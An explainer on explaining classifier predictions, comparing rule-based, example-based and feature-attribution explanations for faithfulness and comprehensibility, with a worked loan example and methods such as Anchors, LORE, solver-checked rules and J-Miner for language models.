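# Explaining a model's predictions with rules, examples or feature attributions, and comparing the results for faithfulness and comprehensibility

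## What each kind of explanation tells the reader about a prediction

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and not spam, and a credit model sorts loan applications into approve and decline. A case's features are the pieces of information that describe it, such as an applicant's income and debts, the words of an email, or the pixels of a photograph. The program's prediction is the class it outputs, even if that class has nothing to do with the future. Programmers usually have a learning algorithm produce the decision procedure instead of writing it themselves. They collect past cases with known outcomes, called the training data, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes. Language models are trained in much the same way, but they predict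 text.

The resulting procedure is often too large for anyone to follow. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues note in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) that ResNet, a popular design for image classifiers, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Someone who wants to know why the model gave a certain output therefore needs an explanation that is smaller than the model.

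In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) reviewed explanation methods for an audience without technical training and found that their output took a few recurring forms, built from rules, examples or features. A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement giving conditions under which the model makes a certain prediction. An example-based explanation is one or more cases, usually from the training data, meant to account for a prediction. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it counted for or against the prediction. Attributions are the most common kind, at least in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 58 user studies with feature importance, 14 with examples and 10 with rules.

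### One approval, explained by a rule, by cases and by scores

The differences are easy to see in a model small enough to write out in full. Its inputs are three yes/no features of a loan applicant: steady income, low debt, and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot). The model approves applicants who have a steady income and either low debt or a guarantor. All eight combinations of features are equally common.

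| Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve (Ana) |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | decline |
| no | yes | yes | decline |
| no | yes | no | decline |
| no | no | yes | decline |
| no | no | no | decline |

Ana has a steady income, low debt and no guarantor, and the model approves her. One rule that explains the approval is "if income is steady and debt is low, the model approves." This rule holds for everyone with those two features, with or without a guarantor, but the reader learns nothing from it about anyone else. A reader who mistakes it for the lender's whole policy could wrongly conclude that high debt means refusal, when in fact a guarantor makes up for high debt. A true rule can also include unnecessary conditions. "If income is steady, debt is low and there is no guarantor,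 the model approves" is also true of this model, but it would leave the reader thinking that the missing guarantor had helped.

Instead of a rule, Ana could see a similar case. Ben, an applicant from the training data, also has a steady income and low debt, and the model approves him too. Unlike Ana, he has a guarantor. This explanation implies that the model treats Ana as it treats Ben, but it doesn't show which of their shared features matter. Steady income alone might be enough, or low debt alone might. Carla has a steady income and no guarantor, like Ana, but her debt is high and the model declines her. She is a contrastive example, a case similar to the one explained that received a different prediction (Jin and colleagues call it a counterfactual example). Since she and Ana differ only in debt, debt must be the reason their predictions differ.

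*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) notes that, unlike rules, examples require users to infer the underlying rule themselves. This is easy when each case has three features. But two photographs, or two applicants with three hundred features each, differ in so many ways that a reader may well infer the wrong rule.

Examples are ambiguous in a second way. Ben might appear because he resembles Ana, or because the model learned from his case to approve people like her, and these are separate claims. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) retrieve training text similar to a language model's output, and they claim only that it is similar. To claim that the text influenced the output, they would have had to estimate how the model would have turned out without it. Ben could also be a prototype, a stored case (or part of one)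 that represents a class and with which the model compares new inputs. He would make a good one because every feature is in his favour.

A feature attribution for Ana might give steady income a high positive score, low debt a somewhat lower one, and the missing guarantor a slightly negative one. She can take this in at a glance, and she learns that having no guarantor weighed against her, which neither the rule nor Ben's case shows. She does not learn how the features combine. A model that simply adds up points could produce the same scores, but in this model low debt counts for nothing without a steady income. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same criticism of saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image according to their scores. In her example, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute"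 in a photograph of a dog look essentially the same. Such a map shows a viewer which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

It is also unclear how to interpret a score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that one can read a set of scores as a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or just as a way to pick out the few features that matter. The choice matters even for Ana. The model would decline her if either her income became unsteady or her debt became high, so the two scores should be equal if they are read as forecasts. Across all applicants, however, income has a stronger case for ranking first, because nobody gets a loan without steady income, while a guarantor can stand in for low debt.

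American law requires a lender that turns down an application to send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the regulation says those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Carla's notice could list high debt and the lack of a guarantor, and she would not learn from it that fixing either one would be enough.

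### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a loan officer tells Ana that the model approved her because it approves anyone with low debt. This explanation sounds sensible but is false, because the model declines people who have low debt and no steady income. The model does approve anyone who has a steady income and a guarantor, however high their debt, although a cautious banker may find that rule hard to believe.

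Most later writers use the definitions of faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg gave in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. The officer's remark is plausible but unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

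In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) separates descriptive explanations, which are as close to the model as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the reader. Herman counts even simplification as persuasion, such as cutting a decision tree (a branching chart of questions) from forty levels to ten. By this strict standard, few usable explanations of large models would count as descriptive. Language models have since made plausible explanations very easy to produce, because they can write fluent reasons for their own answers. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such text can persuade readers without reflecting the computation behind the answer.

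If the properties are separate, asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlighting looked meaningful, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

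An attribution has to be checked against the model's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues call it faithful if its scores predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input or the model's internal state. They add that training must have prepared the model for that kind of altered input or state. The loan model meets this condition because every combination of features occurs. Deleting a word from a sentence or greying out half a photograph, however, may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's response poor evidence about the role of the missing part. Tests that differ in such details can give different results for the same explanation.

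Matching the model's outputs is not always enough either. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a simpler stand-in that uses race could give the same output as the model on a large share of inputs. The stand-in would then have high fidelity, but it would still misrepresent the model, which never used race.

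Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

### Completeness and comprehensibility

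Ana's rule is entirely faithful, but only for applicants with a steady income and low debt. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Gilpin and colleagues put it in terms of foresight: an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. Adding the guarantor route to Ana's rule, and the fact that the model declines everyone else, would make it fully complete. For a neural network one can always reach full completeness by printing every parameter and every operation, and nobody would be the wiser. Gilpin and colleagues therefore set completeness against interpretability, by which they mean a description simple enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to understand. They want researchers to judge a method along the whole range from its simplest output to its most complete. They also consider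 it unethical to win trust with a simplified description when users cannot grasp its limits. (The vocabulary is not settled. Shanklin and colleagues found authors who use "completeness" or "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.)

Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and use an explanation, and it is measured by what they can do after seeing one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tests that researchers still rely on. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change for the model to give a different one. In a variant of this second test, the person predicts how a particular change would alter the output.

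Someone who has read Ana's rule should easily predict that the model approves Ben. The rule doesn't cover an applicant with a steady income, high debt and a guarantor, so the same reader may stretch it too far and answer "decline". A wrong answer can thus come from an explanation that is hard to read or from one that is easy to read but incomplete. In the counterfactual version, the reader might be asked what would make the model decline Ana. Anyone who has seen Carla's case can answer at once that high debt would.

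People's ratings of their own understanding can mislead, though collecting them is quicker than testing people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers and found that explanations increased people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their measured understanding.

### One prediction or the whole model, after training or by design

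Ana wants to know about her own application, while a regulator looking for discrimination wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these needs local and global, and their example of a local one is knowing why a particular loan application was rejected. Studies with users mostly use local explanations. In the healthcare review, 69 studies used them and only four used global explanations alone.

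Rules can be classed as either global or local explanations. Jin and colleagues class them as global, while Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025) lists anchors, which are rules built around one prediction, among the local methods. Both classifications can be reasonable, since a rule like Ana's starts from a single applicant but holds for a group. Her scores and similar cases are about her alone, and applying them to other applicants requires a further assumption.

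Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post hoc explanation is computed after training, by a method separate from the model. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, and each kind of explanation is exact for some models of this sort. In a short list of if-then rules, the rule that fires is the reason for the prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the most similar stored cases and returns their most common class, so showing those cases explains the prediction fully, as *Methods Overview* notes. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the products are natural scores for the features.

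Rudin wants models of this sort to be used for all high-stakes decisions. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace the model. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the reader cannot tell which. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate.

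As she acknowledges, her case is strongest for tables of meaningful features. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Attention weights, for example, set how much a network draws on each part of its input. Researchers long treated these weights as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Readable design looked least promising for language models, and the evidence for it there is recent. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B so that each output splits exactly into contributions from labelled concepts plus a remainder, which they report. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They claim only that certain questions about the model's outputs have reliable answers, not that people can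 understand the whole model.

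## Finding a rule for one prediction and checking it

Anyone who can run a model can look for a rule behind one of its predictions, even if they can't interpret its internals. They change the input in many ways, run the model on each version, and see which features must stay fixed to keep the prediction the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated this search in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule that fixes some of the input's features so that changing the others almost never changes the prediction. The method, also called Anchors, works with any classifier because it uses only the model's outputs.

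### Growing a rule by sampling

The user must first decide how to alter the input. For a table, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule and copy the rest of the row from another case in the data. For a sentence, they keep the rule's words and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. For a photograph, they divide it into patches, keep the rule's patches and paste another photograph over the rest. Each method defines a probability distribution over altered inputs, which they call D.

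Write x for the input, f(x) for the model's prediction, A for a rule that x satisfies, and z for an altered input drawn from D. Then precision and coverage are:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

cov(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Sampling can only estimate precision, so they ask for a high probability that the rule meets the threshold:

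maximise cov(A), subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ at 0.05, which leaves a 5% chance of accepting a rule that falls short.

In Ana's case, D is just the eight equally common combinations of features, so one can work out every candidate rule exactly.

| Rule for Ana's approval | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no conditions | 37.5% | 100% |
| steady income | 75% | 50% |
| low debt | 50% | 50% |
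| no guarantor | 25% | 50% |
| steady income and low debt | 100% | 25% |
| steady income and no guarantor | 50% | 25% |
| all three | 100% | 12.5% |

The search begins with the empty rule, which covers everyone and has a precision of 37.5% because the model approves three of the eight combinations. It then tries each of Ana's features as a first condition. Steady income gives the highest precision, 75%, but this is below the threshold, so the search adds a second condition. Low debt raises the precision to 100% and lowers the coverage to 25%. The rule now meets the threshold, so the search ends. A third condition would halve the coverage without raising the precision.

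With a real model, every precision in such a table has to be estimated by running the model on samples. Anchors needs fewer samples because it treats choosing among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each rule has an estimated precision and a range around it that narrows as samples accumulate. At each step, the algorithm draws one sample for the rule with the highest estimate and one for the other rule with the highest upper bound. It stops when the first rule's lower bound is above the second's upper bound, or within a small tolerance of it. Clearly worse rules therefore use few samples.

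The winning rule still has to pass the 95% precision threshold. If the threshold lies inside the range for the rule's precision, sampling continues until the whole range is on one side. This can take many samples, because a rule with a true precision of exactly 95% would match the model on 20 samples in a row about 36% of the time. The chance of an unbroken run of matches drops below 5% only when the run reaches 59 samples.

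A search that grows a single rule this way cannot undo a poor early choice, and it returns a short rule that may not have the highest coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes aLIME, the predecessor of Anchors, which worked this way and looked for the shortest rule above the threshold. Anchors instead keeps the ten best candidates at each length and, of the rules that pass the threshold, returns the one with the highest coverage. It also discards any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage. The search always ends, though the rule it returns may repeat every feature of the input. Explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and later work such as *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules.

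Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on fresh cases from three datasets (income, rearrest and loans) with three types of model. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to the target or above it. Coverage was much lower. The average rule covered 28.6% of cases for the simplest loan model but only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted rearrest. A reader who wants to understand the whole model therefore needs several rules, and it helps to choose them so that they overlap little. For one of the rearrest models, a random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen ones together covered about half. (In a small test with 26 people, anchors also helped readers predict the models' outputs.)

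### Reading a rule from a small decision tree

Ana's anchor shows what secured her approval but not what would have lost it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a method that finds both with one small decision tree. LORE first generates about a thousand artificial cases that resemble the one to explain, half with the same prediction and half with the opposite one. It starts from copies of the original case, swaps features between copies, changes some at random, and keeps the versions that have the desired prediction and stay closest to the original. After ten rounds, many of the cases lie near the boundary where the prediction changes. LORE then trains the decision tree to reproduce the model's predictions on all these cases.

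The path the original case takes through the tree becomes the rule. The paths to the opposite prediction that require the fewest changes to the case become contrasting rules. In one example, a tree denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny", and the contrasting rules show that either a higher income or a different job would reverse the decision.

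Suppose the tree for Ana tests income, then debt, then the guarantor. Her rule is again "steady income and low debt", and the contrasting rules show that she would lose approval if her income became unsteady or her debt high. However, a tree that tests the guarantor before debt fits all eight combinations equally well, and nothing in the training procedure favours the first tree over this one. Ana's path through the second tree includes the unnecessary condition "no guarantor".

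The tree is also a second model, and its predictions can differ from those of the model it explains. On two of the datasets that Guidotti and colleagues used, COMPAS and a set of German credit records, LORE's trees matched the models on about 99% of the artificial cases, but the trees had been trained on those same cases. On the case it was supposed to explain, the tree gave a different prediction from the model 5.8% of the time for COMPAS and 7.5% of the time for German credit. When the two differ, the rule explains a prediction that the model never made, so anyone using LORE should compare the predictions before reading the rule.

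Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, object to the artificial cases because they found that many branches of LORE's trees contain no real cases. A contrasting rule from one of these "phantom branches" may require a combination of features that cannot occur. They also showed that random sampling can produce different rules for the same case on repeated runs. LUX fits its tree mostly to real cases from the surrounding region and adds artificial ones only where the model is uncertain or one class is scarce.

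Bobek and Nalepa compared four methods on 57 datasets and ranked them from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). LUX had an average rank of 3.40 for fidelity, against 2.54 for LORE and 1.58 for Anchors, and its rules used the fewest features. Its coverage was no better than that of Anchors. The ranking somewhat disadvantages methods that sometimes find no rule, because each failure received the minimum score. Bobek and Nalepa acknowledge that LUX is slow on large datasets and needs a sensible measure of distance between cases, which is hard to define for text and images.

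A tree is more useful for someone who wants to change an outcome, because it also provides the contrasting rules. Anchors is better for someone who wants to know how often the rule holds, since it measures the rule's precision against the model itself.

### Proving that a rule has no exceptions

Sampling can miss exceptions to a rule. If the model can be written as logical and arithmetic constraints, a program called a solver can determine whether any possible input is an exception. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for boosted trees, a popular type of model for tabular data that adds up scores from many small decision trees.

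Their procedure works in the opposite direction from Anchors, starting with all the features of the case and trying to remove them one at a time. After each removal, the solver searches for an input that shares the remaining features but gets a different prediction. If it finds one, the removed feature goes back in; otherwise it stays out.

For Ana, removing "no guarantor" is safe, because the model approves everyone with a steady income and low debt. Removing "low debt" as well would break the rule, and the solver would return Carla as the exception, because she has a steady income but the model declines her. Removing "steady income" fails too. This leaves the rule that Anchors found, now with a proof that it is sufficient and that neither condition can be dropped. Researchers call such a rule an abductive explanation. Finding one takes one call to the solver per feature. Finding the shortest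 sufficient rule is much harder. For the German credit data, it took 63 seconds per case on average, compared with about 8 seconds to repair a faulty rule one feature at a time.

A single solver call is enough to check a rule from another source. In one example, a small model classifies animals, and Anchors explains that it classifies a pit viper as a reptile because the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets these four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's repaired rule has six conditions, including a tail and no legs, and has no exceptions.

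Ignatiev and colleagues then checked Anchors' rules for every distinct case in five datasets.

| Data | Anchors rules with an exception | Conditions in the Anchors rule (average) | Conditions in the proved rule (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest, North Carolina | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Rearrest, COMPAS | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

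These failure rates come from a very strict test. A single exception counts as a failure, even if the rule is right 99.9% of the time and the exception is a combination of features that no real person has. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the test on the grounds that Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule under which the other features "do not matter". Their formula, however, requires only 95% precision.

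It is fairer to measure how often the rules fail. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, estimated this for small neural networks by counting how many of all the possible inputs that satisfy a rule get the stated prediction. For 300 cases from each of three datasets, Anchors reported an average precision above 99%. The precision estimated by counting was lower by an average of 34 percentage points for income, 25 for rearrest and 13 for loans. When they counted only inputs that differed from the original case in at most half of the remaining features, the gaps shrank to 20, 21 and 8 points.

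Part of the gap arises because Narodytska and colleagues give every combination of features equal weight, while Anchors samples from rows of real data. Ribeiro and colleagues found a precision close to their 95% target on new rows from the same three datasets, though with other models. So an anchor seems to be fairly reliable for people like those in the data but unreliable for people with unusual combinations of features.

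### How far proofs scale

For boosted trees of the size that Ignatiev and colleagues used, checking a rule took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, so there is little reason to skip it. But a proved rule guarantees only the predicted class, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out. Two applicants can satisfy the same proved rule even if the model approves one with near certainty and the other only narrowly.

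The check is far more difficult for large neural networks. It is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by first finding a rule for a smaller network, built so that any rule sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. That rule may contain unnecessary features, which the method removes as it makes the smaller network more detailed.

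In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) replace exact calculation with bounds on how far the network's outputs can move. They used these bounds to produce the first explanations of this type for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The bounds can overestimate this movement, so the explanation may keep pixels that make no difference. The guarantee also covers only images in which every pixel stays within a small distance of its original value, so it would not apply if someone replaced the whole background, even if the pixels in the rule stayed the same.

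Speed also depends on removing many pixels at once, which is risky because a prediction may stay the same when either of two features is removed but change when both are. For example, the model would still approve Ben, the applicant with a steady income, low debt and a guarantor, if he had high debt or no guarantor, but it would decline him if he had both problems. FAME therefore calculates a joint bound for the whole group of pixels before removing any of them.

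### The same model with different applicants

Precision depends on D as well as on the model. Suppose the lender's data contain 100 applicants with a steady income, and only four of them have both high debt and no guarantor. The model declines those four and approves the other 96. "Steady income" now has a precision of 96% and passes the threshold. It also covers more people than "steady income and low debt", so Anchors would select it. The model hasn't changed, but the explanation no longer includes debt. Carla, one of the four, would read that a steady income is enough for approval and wonder why the model declined her.

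The way Anchors alters inputs can also create cases that never occur. When it fixes a few features and copies the rest of the row from someone else, it may produce a retired 19-year-old. For a photograph of a beagle, the anchor consisted of parts of the dog, and the test images showed these parts underwater, in the sky and on a human body. The network still classified many of these images as a beagle with high confidence, which shows that it doesn't need legs or a plausible setting to recognise one.

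A rule's precision means little unless the reader knows how the samples were produced. A simple test is to recompute it with a second distribution, for example using real rows first and then all combinations of input values weighted equally. If the figure drops sharply, the rule's precision depends on which inputs are common.

### Several rules for one case, and very long rules

Ben's approval has two equally good explanations: "steady income and low debt" and "steady income and a guarantor". Both have a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%, and neither contains an unnecessary condition. The solver's procedure returns one or the other depending only on whether it tries to remove the guarantor or the low debt first. *ExplAIner* (2026) even constructs decision trees for which one case has exactly two sufficient explanations with no feature in common.

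If Ben sees only the first rule, he may conclude that his guarantor was irrelevant and release her from the promise. That would be harmless today, but if his debt later rose, a new application would fail. A sufficient rule does not show that the other features are unimportant. Repeating the search with a different order or random seed will often find another rule. The order can also affect the length of the rule, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

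Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input, in which case at least one of them must be wrong for that input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, but suggest warning the user if it happens and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

Rules become long when a case lies near the boundary between two predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married, white, blue-collar worker to whom a model assigns a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change reverses the prediction, so the anchor needs nine of the twelve features and applies to hardly anyone else. Readers can infer from the rule's length that the case was near the boundary, but Ribeiro and colleagues think a feature attribution may be more informative for such cases.

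Rules can also become long when a boundary depends on how two features compare. For example, if a lender approves anyone whose income is more than twice their debt, the boundary is a slanted line on a graph of income against debt. An ordinary rule can only compare each feature with a fixed number, so a set of such rules has to approximate the line with a staircase, and a more accurate approximation needs more steps. Bobek and Nalepa observed this in LORE and Anchors. LUX shortens the rule by allowing conditions that compare two features directly, although Bobek and Nalepa concede that such conditions are hard to understand without a plot.

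### Accurate rules that hid race and gender

Rules can expose discrimination. One anchor for a model that predicted rearrest included the conditions "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. But a model may still be using race even if a rule doesn't include it.

When features are correlated, an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features from the model. In Rudin's example, the stand-in used race and the model did not. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even at 100% fidelity. If two features always have the same value, the model can use one and the explanation the other.

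Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations could mislead people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features in a set of bail records a model should use when predicting whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and failures to appear. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so they could show it to some participants directly.

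Next they produced three other sets of rules to explain the whole model, with a fidelity between 97.3% and 98.9%. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- |
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two approved features | 10% |
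| Rules with none of the four | 70% |
| Rules with the two approved features, without race or gender | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each group had about ten students, but the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is too large to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

Lakkaraju and Bastani made these rules misleading on purpose. They took an existing method for building rule sets, barred it from using race and gender, and rewarded it for using the approved features. A company that wanted to hide discrimination could do the same. Misleading rules could also arise by accident, because a rule can score about as high on fidelity when it replaces the feature the model uses with one that closely tracks it.

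Exposing the problem requires separating the correlated features, for instance by changing only a defendant's race and running the model again. More data of the same kind would not help. A solver separates the features systematically by checking every combination of them, however rare. The rare combinations made the exact checks seem a harsh test of Anchors, but they are also where a model that uses race behaves differently from one that uses a correlated feature.

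Letting readers question the model may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more students a tool that could show, on request, how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one said they would trust the model.

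## Recovering rules from language models

A condition such as "income is steady" means the same thing for every applicant, but a word's meaning depends on its context. "Bad" appears in "not bad at all", and many hostile reviews never use it. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training six copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, each to sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam. For each classifier, they fitted a rule that depended only on which of 16 informative words the text contained. The rule matched 92.3% of the spam classifier's outputs, but only 61.0% of the outputs of a classifier for toxic comments, compared with 57.2% for always guessing that classifier's more common output.

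An anchor can use words as its conditions because it explains only one prediction. Gao and colleagues wanted one rule for the whole classifier, so they looked for better conditions inside the model.

### Turning hidden signals into conditions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. The state after the last layer determines a score for each token that could come next. The states after earlier layers can't be interpreted as directly.

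J-Miner, the method that Gao and colleagues built, attaches words to these states with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the final state at the same token and at later ones, averaged over many texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, tokens t, and tokens t′ at or after t

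word scores = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, h_final is the state after the last layer, norm rescales the state, and W_U is the model's matrix for turning a final state into token scores. The top words are those that the state makes the model more likely to output, now or later, across contexts. The lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues found its output mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. J-Miner therefore uses only the last ten of the model's 24 layers.

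J-Miner records the three highest-scoring words at every token of a text in each of those ten layers. It removes words that would reveal the answer, such as "spam" and "toxic". Each remaining word becomes a yes/no variable, which is "yes" for a text if J-Miner recorded the word anywhere in it.

This produces hundreds or thousands of variables, so J-Miner ranks them. Suppose "click" surfaces in 80% of the messages that the classifier labels as spam and in 10% of the others, a gap of 70 points. If both classes count equally, the rule "spam if 'click' surfaces" matches the classifier 85% of the time (the average of 80% and 90%). Gao and colleagues prove that no other rule using only this variable can do better. J-Miner discards words that surface in fewer than 3% of texts and usually keeps the 16 with the widest gaps.

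It then combines them in one of two ways. A Boolean rule joins up to five conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A scorecard gives each variable a weight and adds up the weights of those that surfaced:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆

Each c is 1 if the variable surfaced and 0 if not, and the scorecard outputs the first class when z is above zero. J-Miner fits both kinds of rule to the classifier's own outputs instead of the correct labels, because the rules are meant to reproduce the classifier, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues then froze the variables and rules and tested them on new texts, 300 for spam and 600 for each of the other tasks.

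The classifier labelled one of these texts, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", as negative. "Amazing", "bad" and "worse" all surfaced. "Amazing" counted towards a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" counted more heavily against it, so the scorecard also gave a negative label. The Boolean rule gave the same label, because it allows a positive one only if neither "bad" nor "worse" surfaces.

### How fidelity grows with the number of variables

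The table gives the scorecards' fidelity, in per cent, for different numbers of variables. The last column is for rules that use literal words.

| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 16 literal words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 95.0 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment | 69.8 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.7 | 87.3 | 62.3 |
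| Formality | 83.3 | 85.3 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 78.7 |
| Film reviews | 76.0 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 69.8 |
| Toxicity | 77.8 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 61.0 |
| Sarcasm | 58.3 | 63.7 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 66.3 |
| Mean | 76.7 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 71.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variables. Going from 1 to 4 variables raises the mean by about 8 points, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by 2.5. Sarcasm is the exception, since its scorecard still improves by almost 8 points over that last range. The short Boolean rules come close to the scorecards, with a mean of 86.0%.

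These figures look better than they are, because always guessing the more common class already matches 53.7% of outputs on average. A single variable closes about half the gap between that baseline and a perfect match, and 16 variables close about three quarters of it. The advantage over literal words held for five other classifiers, built from larger Qwen models and from models by other developers. It almost disappeared on a harder hate-speech task with more than two classes, where the scorecard matched 66.0% of outputs and the word rule matched 65.3%.

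Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the signals do more than echo a label the classifier has already chosen. If they did only that, the rules would explain little. The evidence comes from layer 14, the earliest they used. For sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, the answer the lens found at the point where the classifier gives its label matched the final output only 54.7% to 60.3% of the time, while scorecards built from the text's signals at the same layer matched it 83.0% to 89.0% of the time.

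### What an 89% match leaves out

The scorecards had a mean fidelity of 88.8%, so they failed to match about one in nine of the classifiers' outputs. They matched about 90% of the correct outputs but only 66.2% of the errors (186 of 281 on the test texts). When a two-class scorecard fails to reproduce an error, it gives the right answer, so an auditor who studied only the scorecards would miss about a third of the classifiers' mistakes.

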